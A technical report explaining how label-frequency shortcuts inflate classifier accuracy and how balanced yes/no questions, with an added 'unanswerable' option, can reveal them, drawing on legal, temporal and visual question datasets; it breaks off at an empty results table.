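# Using balanced yes/no questions to test whether a classifier relies on label frequencies

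## What is a label-frequency shortcut?

A classifier is a system that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. For example, it may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a sentence from a contract "fair" or "unfair". Some classifiers are models trained on labelled examples for one task, and others are general-purpose language models prompted to choose a label. The usual measure of performance for both is accuracy, the share of inputs for which the classifier's label matches the one that human annotators chose.

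A classifier uses a label-frequency shortcut when it chooses a label because that label is common, rather than because of evidence in the input. Labels rarely occur equally often. A label's base rate is the share of examples in a dataset that carry it, and when one label has a high base rate, a classifier can reach high accuracy by giving that label every time. The accuracy of always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline. Even if a classifier uses the shortcut only when the input provides little evidence, its score will overstate how well it can classify from the input alone.

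### Unfair clauses in online contracts

Terms of service are a good example because nearly all of their sentences are unobjectionable. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) collected the terms of 50 online platforms and marked the sentences that contain a potentially unfair clause under EU consumer law, such as "the Services may change from time to time, at our discretion". Excluding fragments of fewer than five words, the corpus has 9,414 sentences, of which 1,032 (11%) contain such a clause. A classifier that answers "fair" to every sentence is therefore right about 89% of the time on this corpus, but it finds none of the clauses that the corpus is meant to help people find.

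The skew gets worse when the question is about one kind of unfairness. Lippi and colleagues distinguished eight types, from limitation of liability (296 clauses) down to compulsory arbitration (44). *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of English legal benchmarks, includes the corpus as UNFAIR-ToS and asks a classifier to name the unfair types, if any, in each sentence. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) used three of the types as separate yes/no tasks. About 97% of the raw examples for these tasks are negative, so always answering "no" scores 0.97, even though that answer carries no information about any clause. Azizi and colleagues therefore cut each task down to 76 items, half of them positive, so that the same rule scores 0.5.

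A high majority baseline also makes real achievements hard to see. The best system that Lippi and colleagues built had a precision of 0.83 (the share of flagged sentences that were unfair) and a recall of 0.80 (the share of unfair sentences that it flagged). If those averages over contracts held for the whole pool of sentences, its accuracy would be roughly 0.96. The system would save a consumer lawyer a good deal of reading, yet that accuracy is only about seven points above that of the majority rule, which finds no unfair sentences.

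A similar pattern appears in *LexGLUE*'s own results, though the models are now dated. Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, beat a simple word-count classifier by only 1.3 points (96.0 to 94.7) on a measure that pools all decisions, where common labels dominate. On a measure that gives every label equal weight, it won by 8 points (83.0 to 75.0).

### Evidence and base rates in one equation

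How much of an answer comes from the input, and how much from the base rate? For a classifier that works with probabilities, Bayes' rule gives an exact division. Let x be the input and let y and y′ be two labels that compete for it. Then

log[ p(y|x) / p(y′|x) ] = log[ p(x|y) / p(x|y′) ] + log[ p(y) / p(y′) ]

The left-hand side is the posterior log odds, which measures how strongly the classifier should prefer y to y′ given the input. If it is positive, y is the better answer. The first term on the right compares how likely the input would be if y were the true label with how likely it would be if y′ were. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses the established name for this term, the weight of evidence. The last term, the prior log odds, compares the two labels' base rates and is the same for every input. *The distribution of calibrated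 likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) also points out that the prior log odds depends only on the priors and the weight of evidence only on the likelihoods.

Lippi and colleagues list "sole discretion" among the word pairs most useful for telling unfair clauses from fair ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it occurs in 30% of unfair clauses and 10% of fair ones. Its presence is then 3-to-1 evidence for the rare label, "unfair". *Text to Trust* (2025), which works with the same corpus, counts 8,382 fair clauses and 1,032 unfair ones, or about 8 to 1. This example uses 9 to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Out of 1,000 clauses, 900 are then fair and 100 unfair, and "sole discretion" occurs in 90 of the fair ones and 30 of the unfair ones. A clause containing these words is therefore three times as likely to be fair as unfair, even though the words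 are evidence for "unfair". In the equation's terms, log 3 − log 9 = −log 3.

A classifier that weighs the evidence correctly will answer "fair" here, because the evidence raises the chance of unfairness only from 10% to 25%. A system that ignored the clause completely would also answer "fair". Their answers differ only when the evidence for unfairness is stronger than 9 to 1, enough to outweigh the base rate. With skewed data, few inputs have evidence that strong, and accuracy can distinguish the two systems only on those inputs.

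Equal base rates distinguish the two systems. If there are 500 fair and 500 unfair clauses, and the wording within each class is as before, "sole discretion" occurs in 50 fair clauses and 150 unfair ones. The last term of the equation is now zero, so a classifier that weighs the evidence answers "unfair" for these 200 clauses and is right 75% of the time. The system that always answers "fair" is right on 25% of them and on 50% of all clauses.

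Ordinary training does not keep the two terms separate. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes that when a few labels account for most of the examples, a model trained to minimise its misclassifications mixes the label frequencies into what it learns about the inputs. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) reviews the standard way to remove them after training, which is to subtract log p(y) from the model's score for each label. In the worked case, this means dividing 75% by 0.9 and 25% by 0.1, which restores the 3 to 1 ratio in favour of "unfair". The correction requires knowing the label frequencies and having access to the model's scores, which must be reasonably good probabilities.

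### When is it legitimate to use a base rate?

Using the base rate is legitimate under Bayes' rule. If the test data have the same base rates as the training data and accuracy is the only goal, the best possible classifier uses both terms, and one that dropped the prior would do worse. Neglecting base rates is a well-known error, the base-rate fallacy, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that even experts are prone to it. In their example, a fever doubles the odds of flu, but a doctor can conclude very little from that without knowing how common flu currently is.

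A classifier that ignores the base rate can raise many false alarms. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) describe a network trained on 679 lung nodules, 357 of them malignant, that reached about 75% accuracy with similar error rates on both labels. They warn that in a screening programme where only one nodule in a hundred is malignant, the network would send almost one person in four for further examination, nearly all of them needlessly. Always answering "benign" would be 99% accurate. They argue that it makes sense for a model to favour the common label when the training data reflect the real population, but that it should not learn from the label counts when somebody has assembled the data in artificial proportions, because the counts then result from the dataset's design.

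Relying on a base rate can go wrong when the rate changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts that 5% of patients have it. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, so p(x|y) has not changed, but p(y) has. This is called label shift. The classifier still uses the August base rate, which they call "an obsolete prior". That rate was appropriate in August, but in January it biases uncertain cases towards "no pneumonia", so they suspect that the true figure is higher than 5%.

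The rare label may also be the one that matters. Lippi and colleagues wanted lawyers to be able to concentrate on the clauses a classifier had flagged instead of combing through contracts. For that purpose, a missed clause is worse than a false alarm, and a system that always answers "fair" is worthless however accurate it is. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The clause with "sole discretion" in it has a 25% chance of being unfair, so the expected harm is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 for letting it pass and 0.75 for flagging it. The clause should go to the lawyer, and the base rate of 9 to 1 is still part of the calculation. Unequal harms are a reason to abandon the rule of always picking the more likely label, along with the habit of answering "fair" regardless of the clause, which closely imitates that rule.

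When someone offers the score as proof of understanding, stable label rates and mostly correct answers are not enough, because the claim is about how the classifier reaches those answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They mention a language model that appeared to have learned to reason but fell to chance when superficial correlations were removed from the dataset. A preference for the common label fits their definition because it works only while that label stays common. A score of 0.97 on one of the UNFAIR-ToS yes/no tasks is therefore no evidence that a classifier understands unfair terms, since a system that cannot read would get the same score by always giving the common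 label.

### Three sources of frequency information

Most research on shortcuts in text is about cues inside the input. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, sorts them into occurrences of particular words, style, and the concepts a text brings up. Unlike these, the simplest label-frequency shortcut needs no input. There are also more complicated forms, and it helps to distinguish three sources of the shortcut, because removing one can leave the others in place.

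The obvious source of a label-frequency shortcut is the overall label counts, which a classifier learns from its training data, as in the contract example. The majority baseline measures this source.

Label counts can also depend on something else, such as the type of question or the people and events it names. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Equal overall counts would not have prevented this. If half of all scans show pneumonia but nearly all of those come from one hospital, a classifier can still use the hospital to predict the answer. The same could happen with text. A set of questions about the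 order of events could have as many "before" answers as "after" answers, while every question that names an earthquake and its aftershock has the answer "before". A classifier could then answer those questions from the pair of names without using the passage.

The third source is the language model itself. A prompted model may favour "no" over "yes", or A over B, whatever the question, even if it has never seen the dataset's label counts. Azizi and colleagues treat it as established that such a preference exists independently of the input, and they check for it by sending the same question with the input left empty. If the preference happens to match the more common label in a skewed dataset, it can be mistaken for skill. On a task where 97% of the answers are "no", a model that favours "no" for reasons unrelated to contracts will score very well and one that favours "yes" will score very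 badly, though neither has used the clause.

The test for label-frequency shortcuts keeps the inputs and their annotations and turns each label into yes/no questions about the same input. It balances the yes and no answers so that knowing which label is common no longer helps. It also adds questions that cannot be answered from the input, to check whether the classifier responds to what is missing. Separate studies have used these parts, but none seems to combine them all.

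## How are multiple-choice labels turned into balanced yes/no questions?

Suppose annotators have labelled pairs of events in news reports by whether the first came before, after or at the same time as the second. In the original task, a classifier sees the report and the pair of events and picks one of the three labels. In a reformulated test, the question might be "Did the strike end before the election began?" The label named in the question, here "before", is called the asked label. Dataset makers have carried out nearly every step of this conversion, and in one case they had to redo a step.

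### Writing the questions

The conversion starts with one question template per label. Each template has to express what the annotators meant by the label, which may differ from the word's everyday meaning. In *Temporal Information Extraction for Question Answering Using Syntactic Dependencies*, Meng, Rumshisky and Romanov (2017) count one period as "before" another only if it ends before the other starts. If it starts earlier and ends later, their label is "includes". A war that includes a battle began before the battle, so the correct answer to the template "Did X begin before Y?" is "yes", but the answer derived from the annotations would be "no". The template "Did X end before Y began?" avoids this mismatch.

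Templates also produce questions that a classifier can answer without the input. For *AGQA*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala (2021) used 269 handwritten templates to generate 192 million questions about 9,600 short videos. They threw out questions with more than one possible answer in the video, questions that contain their own answer ("What did they hold while holding a blanket?") and questions with the same answer in every video ("Are they wearing clothes?"). The clothes question is the most relevant here, because a classifier can get it right just by learning that the answer is always "yes".

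The templates then turn each item into two questions. One asks about the item's true label, so its answer is "yes", and the other asks about a wrong label, so its answer is "no". The annotations supply the answers for every label, but asking about all of them would unbalance the questions. With K labels, each item would yield one "yes" question and K − 1 "no" questions, and a system that always answers "no" would score (K − 1)/K. That is 67% for three labels and 89% for nine, even if the labels in the original dataset were all equally common.

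*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a test that uses balanced yes/no questions about pictures. It tests whether models that take both images and text report objects that are not there, with questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" According to *RePOPE* (2025), which examines annotation errors in POPE, each image gets six questions, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones.

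### Choosing the wrong labels

Each question whose answer is "no" needs a wrong label to ask about. POPE comes in three versions that differ only in how they choose these absent objects. One version chooses them at random, another uses the most common objects in the whole dataset, and the "adversarial" version uses the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. If a picture shows a plate but no fork or giraffe, a question about a fork is harder to answer correctly than one about a giraffe.

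*SpatialSense* (Yang, Russakovsky and Deng, 2019) shows how much the choice of examples can matter, even when true and false cases are balanced. The task is to decide whether a spatial relation such as "on" or "behind" holds between two objects in a picture. For the main dataset, annotators proposed true and false relations that would fool a simple program given only the objects' names, the relation and the objects' positions in the frame. For a smaller comparison dataset, annotators proposed true relations freely, and false ones were generated at random and then checked by people. Both datasets had equal numbers of true and false cases for every relation. A model that saw only the words scored 69.2% on the comparison dataset and 56.4% on an equally large sample of the main one. The true relations were also harder in the main dataset, so the random choice of false ones does not explain the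 whole gap.

The "no" answers are also correct only if the labels exclude one another, and many label sets overlap. The annotations that Meng and colleagues used have a label "immediately before" as well as "before". If an item is labelled "immediately before", the conversion would produce "Did X end before Y began?" with the answer "no", but most readers would say "yes". Similarly, a chair can be both next to a table and to the left of it, and a sentence in an online contract can be unfair in more than one way. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, collected 1,604 questions that have several correct labels each, between three and four on average, from areas such as law, biomedicine and toxic comments. For these questions, a label that differs from a given true one would often be true as well.

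One solution is to merge or drop overlapping labels before writing questions. Another is to use "no" only where an annotator has rejected the label. *RePOPE* points out that POPE can treat an object without an annotation as absent because annotators had checked every image for all 80 types of object. Yang and colleagues had no such complete record, and asked annotators for false relations directly. If the input doesn't show whether a label applies, neither "yes" nor "no" is right, and the item needs a separate answer.

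### Overall balance and within-label balance

For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items, each with exactly one of three labels, where 700 items are A, 200 are B and 100 are C. Each item yields a "yes" question about its true label and a "no" question about one of the two wrong labels, which are used equally often. The 700 A items produce 350 "no" questions about B and 350 about C. The B items produce 100 about A and 100 about C, and the C items produce 50 about A and 50 about B.

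| Asked label | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | Correct under the rule "yes if asked about A, otherwise no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 150 | 700 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| C | 100 | 450 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,550 |

This test has overall balance, meaning equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across all questions, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But the rule in the last column, which does not use the item, gets 1,550 of 2,000 questions right, or 77.5%.

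That is more than the 70% a classifier would score on the original task by always choosing A, even though the shortcut is the same. Labeling everything A amounts to answering "yes" to every question about A and "no" to every question about B or C. The conversion therefore removes the advantage of always answering "no" but raises the score of the label-frequency shortcut.

The reason is that a common label supplies many "yes" questions and few "no" questions. If a label has base rate p, then a share p of the items yield a "yes" question about it, and a share (1 − p)/(K − 1) yield a "no" question. The "yes" questions are in the majority whenever p is greater than 1/K. So the best rule that uses only the asked label is to answer "yes" for every label with a base rate above 1/K and "no" for the rest, and its score is

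1/2 + Σ (Kp − 1) / [2(K − 1)]

where the sum runs over the labels with p > 1/K. In the example only A qualifies, which gives 0.5 + (2.1 − 1)/4 = 0.775. Overall balance is enough only if all the labels were equally common to begin with.

Choosing wrong labels differently can change where this leak occurs without removing it. In the version of POPE that asks about the most common absent objects, an object that is rare in the dataset is almost never used as a wrong label, so the answer to a question that names it is nearly always "yes".

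Within-label balance requires equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers among the questions about each label, so the asked label no longer predicts the answer. For each label, the smaller of the two counts in the table sets the limit: 150 "yes" and 150 "no" questions about A, 200 of each about B, and 100 of each about C. That leaves 450 pairs, or 900 questions. A rule that depends only on the asked label must give the same answer to all 300 questions about A, so it gets 150 of them right whichever answer it gives. It likewise gets 200 of the 400 questions about B and 100 of the 200 about C right, for a total score of 450 out of 900, or 50%.

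Balancing discards 1,100 questions, including 550 of the 700 "yes" questions about A. Choosing the wrong labels deliberately, instead of splitting them evenly, would save some of these. If A is the wrong label for every B and C item, there are 300 "no" questions about A, and the A items can supply 200 about B and 100 about C. This keeps 1,200 questions, perfectly balanced within each label. But no question then asks about B when the truth is C, or about C when the truth is B, so a classifier that recognises A but cannot tell B from C would score 100%. The even split discards 300 more questions but keeps some of these harder cases in the test.

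The last step is to hold out a test set, and all the questions about an item should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the training data may include "Is it A?" with the answer "yes" for an item whose "Is it B?" is in the test set, and a classifier that has memorised the item can deduce the answer. It is safest to split first and then balance each part, since a random fifth of a balanced set will rarely be exactly balanced. A test-maker may also leave the training questions unbalanced so that the classifier can learn the shortcut. The balanced test then shows how much accuracy the classifier loses by relying on it. Prompted language models also need held-out items if someone has to choose a wording or a cut-off. Xu and colleagues set aside 100 items for choosing cut-offs.

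### Unbalanced and balanced datasets

Yes/no questions can be lopsided, as they are in QA-TempEval, a 2015 contest for programs that extract time relations from text. Meng and colleagues used 79 of its questions for validation, of which 72 have the answer "yes" and 7 have the answer "no". One of the 7 was "unknown" in the original answer key, and they changed it to "no" after reading the article. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 91% of the time. With only 7 "no" questions, each wrong answer lowers the accuracy on them by 14 percentage points. The contest's test set is also lopsided, with 275 "yes" answers and 19 "no", and the answer to all 65 questions about blogs is "yes".

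Contest participants could not just answer "yes" to every question, because they submitted annotations of the text rather than answers. The organisers' software worked out the answers from the annotations, and counted a question as unanswered if the annotations did not connect the two events. The system that Meng and colleagues built got 114 of the 294 test questions right, which beat the contest winner but is far below the 275 that always answering "yes" would have got right. A language model that is asked the same questions directly, however, can answer "yes" every time.

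*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) contains a good example of imbalance between asked labels. One of its datasets uses templates to turn annotations of sixteen properties into statements such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a given sentence. In the development data, the more common answer is right for 65.3% of the statements overall, and for between 52.7% and 96.3% of the statements about each property. Each property has 956 statements, so the average of the sixteen figures, 74.9%, is the score of a rule that uses only the property. A model given the statements without the sentences reached 86.2%. A little under half of its 21-point lead over the majority baseline was therefore available from the asked label alone. Much of the rest presumably came from other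 words in the statement, since a noun such as "expert" or "campaign" can indicate whether a property like sentience applies.

*SpatialSense*, a balanced counterpart, has 17,498 examples of nine spatial relations, with equal numbers of true and false cases for each relation. Knowing that a question is about "under" therefore doesn't help a model guess the answer, but knowing which two objects it is about still does. A model that saw only the relation and the names of the objects scored 60.1% on the test set, and 70.3% on the questions about "under".

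Dataset designers therefore have to decide how narrow the balanced groups should be. AGQA, a dataset of questions about videos, at first followed *GQA* (2019), a dataset of questions about photographs, in balancing the answers both overall and within narrower groups of questions. (*GQA* only thins out the common answers and keeps their order of frequency; for questions with two possible answers, AGQA made both equally likely.) One AGQA group contained all the questions about holding a dish. Exactly half of the answers to questions about whether something exists or happened were "yes", yet a model that never saw the videos got 72.12% of these questions right. The wording of a question can hint at its answer. "Were they holding a dish before opening the refrigerator?" suggests a kitchen, where people do hold dishes. *AGQA 2.0* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Krishna and Agrawala, 2022) made "holding a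 dish before opening the refrigerator" a group of its own, and the score of a model without the videos fell to 50.10%. The stricter procedure kept 2.27 million of 96.85 million questions, a proportion that would leave a dataset of 1,000 items with about 23.

### Yes/no questions as a way to raise accuracy

Splitting a multiple-choice question into yes/no decisions is not new, but researchers have mostly done it to get better multiple-choice answers. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, are the clearest example. In the usual method, a language model gives each option a score, a normalisation makes the scores sum to one, and training minimises −log q(k), where q(k) is the share that goes to the right option k. In their method, TEAM, the model judges each option separately and gives it a probability q⁺ of being right and q⁻ of being wrong. Training minimises

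−log q⁺(k) − Σ log q⁻(i), summed over all wrong options i,

so the model pays for every wrong option that it finds plausible. Its final answer is the option with the highest q⁺, which means that the task is still multiple choice.

The results were mixed, and the models tested are now old. The language model RoBERTa's test accuracy rose from 46.5% to 53.8% on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, but fell from 79.4% to 74.6% on PIQA, where the two options are often nearly identical ways of doing a practical task. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that a model needs to compare such options directly to distinguish them.

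They had no reason to balance the answers, and their figures show the (K − 1)/K problem. Each QASC question has one right option and seven wrong ones, so always answering "wrong" is correct 87.5% of the time. Their stronger model, DeBERTa, rejected all eight options for 37% of the questions and never accepted all eight. They attribute the tendency to reject options to the larger number of wrong options in training. This did little harm to their purpose, because the least implausible option counts as the model's answer even when the model rejects all eight. DeBERTa reached about 75% accuracy this way. It accepted the right option for only 55% of the questions, and a yes/no test would count the other 45% as errors.

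*What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020) used the same kind of split for a purpose closer to this report's. A RoBERTa model correctly answered 84.8% of the questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, and still got 62.8% right when the question itself was missing. The paper proposed training the model on each option separately, on the grounds that a model choosing between options only has to separate the right one slightly from the others. This change in training is meant to discourage shortcuts, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a given classifier uses one.

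### Which classifier does the test describe?

A classifier with a fixed label set cannot answer a new question. For example, a network with three outputs, for A, B and C, gives each item three scores, but it cannot take the question "Is it B?" as input. There are three ways around this, and they do not all test the same thing.

One can retrain the architecture on the converted data, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but the score then measures a new classifier. If that classifier does well on questions with within-label balance, and other cues in the questions do not explain the result, the inputs contain usable evidence and this architecture can learn to use it. The original classifier may still have relied on label frequencies, since 70% of the items in its training data were A. A bad score is also weak evidence about the original, because the new classifier may have had too few questions to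 learn from.

A language model doesn't need retraining, since one can prompt the same model with a different question, but the change of task can itself change the answers. Xu and colleagues compared several prompts on three language models. When the models saw the full list of options, they selected on average 0.25 fewer options per question than were correct. When the prompts went through the options one by one, the shortfall grew to 0.64, and the share of questions with exactly the right selection fell from 33.0% to 30.5%. A good yes/no score shows that the model can answer from the input when asked this way, but not how it chose between A, B and C in the original format. A bad score may reflect a preference for the word "no" or a general difficulty with an unfamiliar format.

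The remaining option is to derive the yes/no answers from the label scores. In the simplest version, the answer is "yes" if the classifier chose the label in the question, and "no" otherwise. The QA-TempEval software similarly derives answers from a system's annotations. Only this design tests the original classifier unchanged. It also detects the shortcut, because a classifier that always chooses A gets 50% on the 900 balanced questions.

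The classifier's yes/no answers follow from the labels it had already chosen, so the test only gives those choices different weights. The score for each label is the average of two rates: how often the classifier assigns the label to items that have it, and how often it does not assign the label to the selected items that lack it. Anyone with the original predictions could calculate both rates without writing any questions. The test can therefore show that a high accuracy depended on the label counts, but it cannot reveal an ability that the original predictions did not already show.

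The scores contain more information than the chosen labels, but using them requires a cut-off, which determines what role the base rate plays. In the earlier example, a contract clause with the words "sole discretion" had a 25% chance of being unfair, against a base rate of 10%. With a cut-off of 50%, the answer to "Is this clause unfair?" is "no". With a cut-off at the base rate, the answer is "yes", because the wording raised the probability of unfairness. The 50% cut-off gives the classifier's best guess about the clause, while the 10% cut-off shows whether the classifier treats the wording as evidence for or against unfairness.

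People often pick the cut-off that works best on some data. *LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) did this with models trained on multiple-choice questions, and these models outperformed ones trained directly on yes/no decisions from the same artificially generated data. So derived answers need not be worse than those of a purpose-built classifier. However, if most of the data used to pick the cut-off have the answer "no", the most accurate cut-off will tend to produce many "no" answers, and label frequencies will again affect the test results. The cut-off should therefore be chosen using held-out questions with the same within-label balance as the test.

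## What does an "unanswerable" option add?

In a yes/no test, "no" can mean that the text contradicts a "yes" or that it doesn't support one. *Yes, No or IDK* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2022) gives the example "Jane, who is a native of Los Angeles, married a lawyer from NYC". The answer to "Was Jane born in France?" is "no", because the sentence rules it out. "Did Jane marry in NYC?" has no answer, because the sentence gives the lawyer's home but not the location of the wedding. A system that can only choose between "yes" and "no" may well answer "no" to both, so its correct answer to the first question doesn't show whether it detected the contradiction or just found no support for "yes". Adding "unanswerable" as a third answer separates the two cases.

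Whether missing information should count as "no" is a matter of convention. If a railway timetable lists no noon train, there is no noon train. Most texts are less complete than timetables, so it is more sensible to assume that an unstated fact may still be true (the "open-world assumption"). *SPARTQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) made this assumption for questions about short descriptions of coloured shapes, whose writers deliberately left out some details. For the automatically generated yes/no questions, the answer is "yes" if the relation in the question follows from the description, "no" if the opposite relation follows, and "Do not Know" otherwise. For example, if a blue circle is above a big triangle and a square is to the left of the triangle, the answer to "Is the square to the left of the circle?" is "Do not Know", because it depends on how far to the left the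 circle is.

Label frequencies can also influence a classifier most when questions are unanswerable. If a news report contains nothing about the order of two events, a classifier that has to choose an order can only rely on which label is more common, or on what it knows about such events in general. This is reasonable when someone has asked for a best guess, but it is an error when the question is whether the report determines the order.

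### Missing information, missing options and uncertainty

An unanswerable question differs from a question with no correct option on the list. Suppose a report states that a strike ended halfway through an election, and the options are "before" and "after". The report gives the timing, but neither option is correct. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests the two cases separately, using true/false items that cannot be verified and multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. The strike example becomes an ordinary question in the yes/no format, where "Did the strike end before the election began?" has the answer "no".

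A system's uncertainty about its answer is also different from a question being unanswerable. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, wanted a system to abstain whenever it would otherwise give a wrong answer. They contrast this with identifying unanswerable questions, where no system or person could infer the answer from the passage. All the questions in their experiments had answers. Their method answered 56% of them, with 80% of those answers correct, and abstained on the other 44%. This spares users many wrong answers, but in a test with an "unanswerable" option, every one of those abstentions would be a mistake. A system can also be quite certain that a passage lacks the information.

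The wording of the option should distinguish a passage that doesn't settle the question from a system that fails to understand the passage. "The passage does not determine the answer" is a claim about the passage, so it can be true or false. "I don't know" can be an accurate reply even when the passage is clear, because the system may have failed to understand it.

### Four ways to build unanswerable questions

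Much of this work follows SQuAD 2.0, the dataset introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). A system has to copy the answer to a question from a Wikipedia paragraph, or abstain if the paragraph does not contain one. Every question in the previous version had an answer, so a system could do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each of these questions had to be relevant to its paragraph, because otherwise a system could detect it by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" When people and systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they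 gave the plausible answer about half the time.

Some unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions become answerable when they are rewritten as yes/no questions. One paragraph states that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and a crowdworker asked "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" No span in the paragraph answers this, so a system should abstain. But the yes/no version, "Did the extinction of the dinosaurs lead to the decline of rainforests?", has the answer "no". Other questions stay unanswerable, such as "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?", asked about a paragraph that only names people who studied the bacterium's role in the Black Death. Anyone converting such a dataset therefore has to recheck each question.

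Test-makers have four main ways of producing unanswerable items, and each leaves a different cue.

The easiest way to make an unanswerable question is to pair a question with another passage, but the topic can give the answer away. If the question is about a strike and the passage is about football, a system can answer "unanswerable" without understanding either. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much easier this makes the task by combining the same answerable questions with different kinds of unanswerable ones. They scored systems on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers and full credit for abstaining correctly. The best of their three systems, trained each time on the kind of data it was tested on, scored 67.6 with the handwritten questions of SQuAD 2.0, 83.0 with questions paired with similar paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 with questions that software had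 made unanswerable by swapping names, numbers and antonyms.

Choosing a more similar passage weakens the topic cue but makes the passage more likely to answer the question. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) examined 100 errors made by their method of detecting unanswerable questions. Half came from a dataset that pairs real users' questions with similar paragraphs from the same article. In that half, 11 of the 25 questions labelled unanswerable were mislabelled, compared with 3 of 25 from SQuAD 2.0. Mislabelling is probably much rarer in the full datasets, because this sample contains only the method's errors.

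Removing the decisive sentence keeps the passage on topic but shortens it, and may leave a "they" that refers to nobody. If only that sentence mentioned the strike, a system can also spot the unanswerable question by checking whether the word "strike" occurs. Test-makers can reduce these cues by deleting an irrelevant sentence from each answerable passage and requiring that both events still appear. They also need to check that the remaining sentences do not imply the answer. In a related design, Lavi and colleagues used questions that depend on several paragraphs and replaced at least one of those paragraphs with a similar but unhelpful one.

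Asking about an unstated detail leaves the passage intact, but the cue is then in the question's wording, because people who write unanswerable questions tend to reuse the same methods. In a sample of 100 from SQuAD 2.0, 9% relied on adding or removing a negation and 20% on an antonym. A partial-input baseline given only the questions can show how well such patterns predict the answer. A stronger precaution is to ask each question about several passages, so that its answer is "yes" for one, "no" for another and "unanswerable" for a third.

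The last way is to use an existing label, such as "vague", which some annotations of event order give to pairs whose order the text leaves open. This suits a reformulated test best, because the inputs and annotations stay the same and the fixed templates give no clue to the answer. But vague pairs may differ from other pairs in ways a system can detect, for example if their events are usually farther apart in the text. Annotators may also have used the label when they could not agree. And some questions about a vague pair can have a definite answer. If a report leaves open whether a strike ended before or during an election, but makes clear that it did not outlast the election, the answer to "Did the strike begin after the election ended?" is "no".

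### BoolQ3L and its companion sets

Sulem and colleagues added the third answer, "IDK" (I don't know), to BoolQ, a large collection of naturally occurring yes/no questions, each with a paragraph that answers it. They randomly chose half of the "yes" questions and half of the "no" questions, and paired each one with the paragraph from elsewhere in BoolQ that shared the most nouns and verbs with the question. They labeled these pairs "IDK" and added them to the originals to produce BoolQ3L, which has 14,141 training questions and 4,906 development questions. For example, the original paragraph for "Do they make a new Lombardi Trophy every year?" confirms that they do, while the paragraph in the IDK version explains who receives the trophy and whom it is named after.

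The main advantage of this design is that every IDK question also occurs with its original answer, so the question alone does not reveal that it is unanswerable. A mismatch in topic between the question and the paragraph can still reveal it. Two of the researchers each checked 100 IDK pairs from the training set and 100 from the development set, and found that 93% to 95% were correctly labelled. But they also judged many of the paragraphs to be unrelated to their questions (33% and 40% in the training sample, and 43% and 63% in the development sample). In one such pair, the shared word was "season", which refers to a television series in the question and to football in the paragraph.

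IDK makes up 33% of the answers in BoolQ3L. Since 62% of the answers in BoolQ's training set are "yes", the BoolQ3L training set is about 42% "yes", 25% "no" and 33% IDK, so neither the three answers nor the original two are balanced.

Sulem and colleagues also made two test sets on other subjects. ACE-YNQA has 999 questions about events in a dataset annotated for event extraction, and 52% of them are IDK. The researchers used a template to generate "yes" questions about whether an event happened at its annotated place or time, and made "no" questions by substituting a random place or time from a list. They wrote the IDK questions by hand, such as "has the loan been paid?" for a text about a bank offering a loan, so a question's form may reveal whether it is IDK. The other set, INSTRUCTIONS, has 70 handwritten questions, 33% of them IDK. For example, one question about the instruction "Change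 the font in Column 4" is whether the font in that column is Arial.

The researchers trained BERT-LARGE, a language model from 2018, on BoolQ3L, and separately on BoolQ for comparison. In three further conditions, they first trained it on MNLI, on a two-label version of MNLI that only separates contradictions from everything else, or on SQuAD 2.0. MNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracies in percent. The two-answer columns leave out the IDK questions.

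| First trained on | BoolQ, two answers | BoolQ3L, three answers | ACE-YNQA, two answers | ACE-YNQA, three answers | INSTRUCTIONS, two answers | INSTRUCTIONS, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
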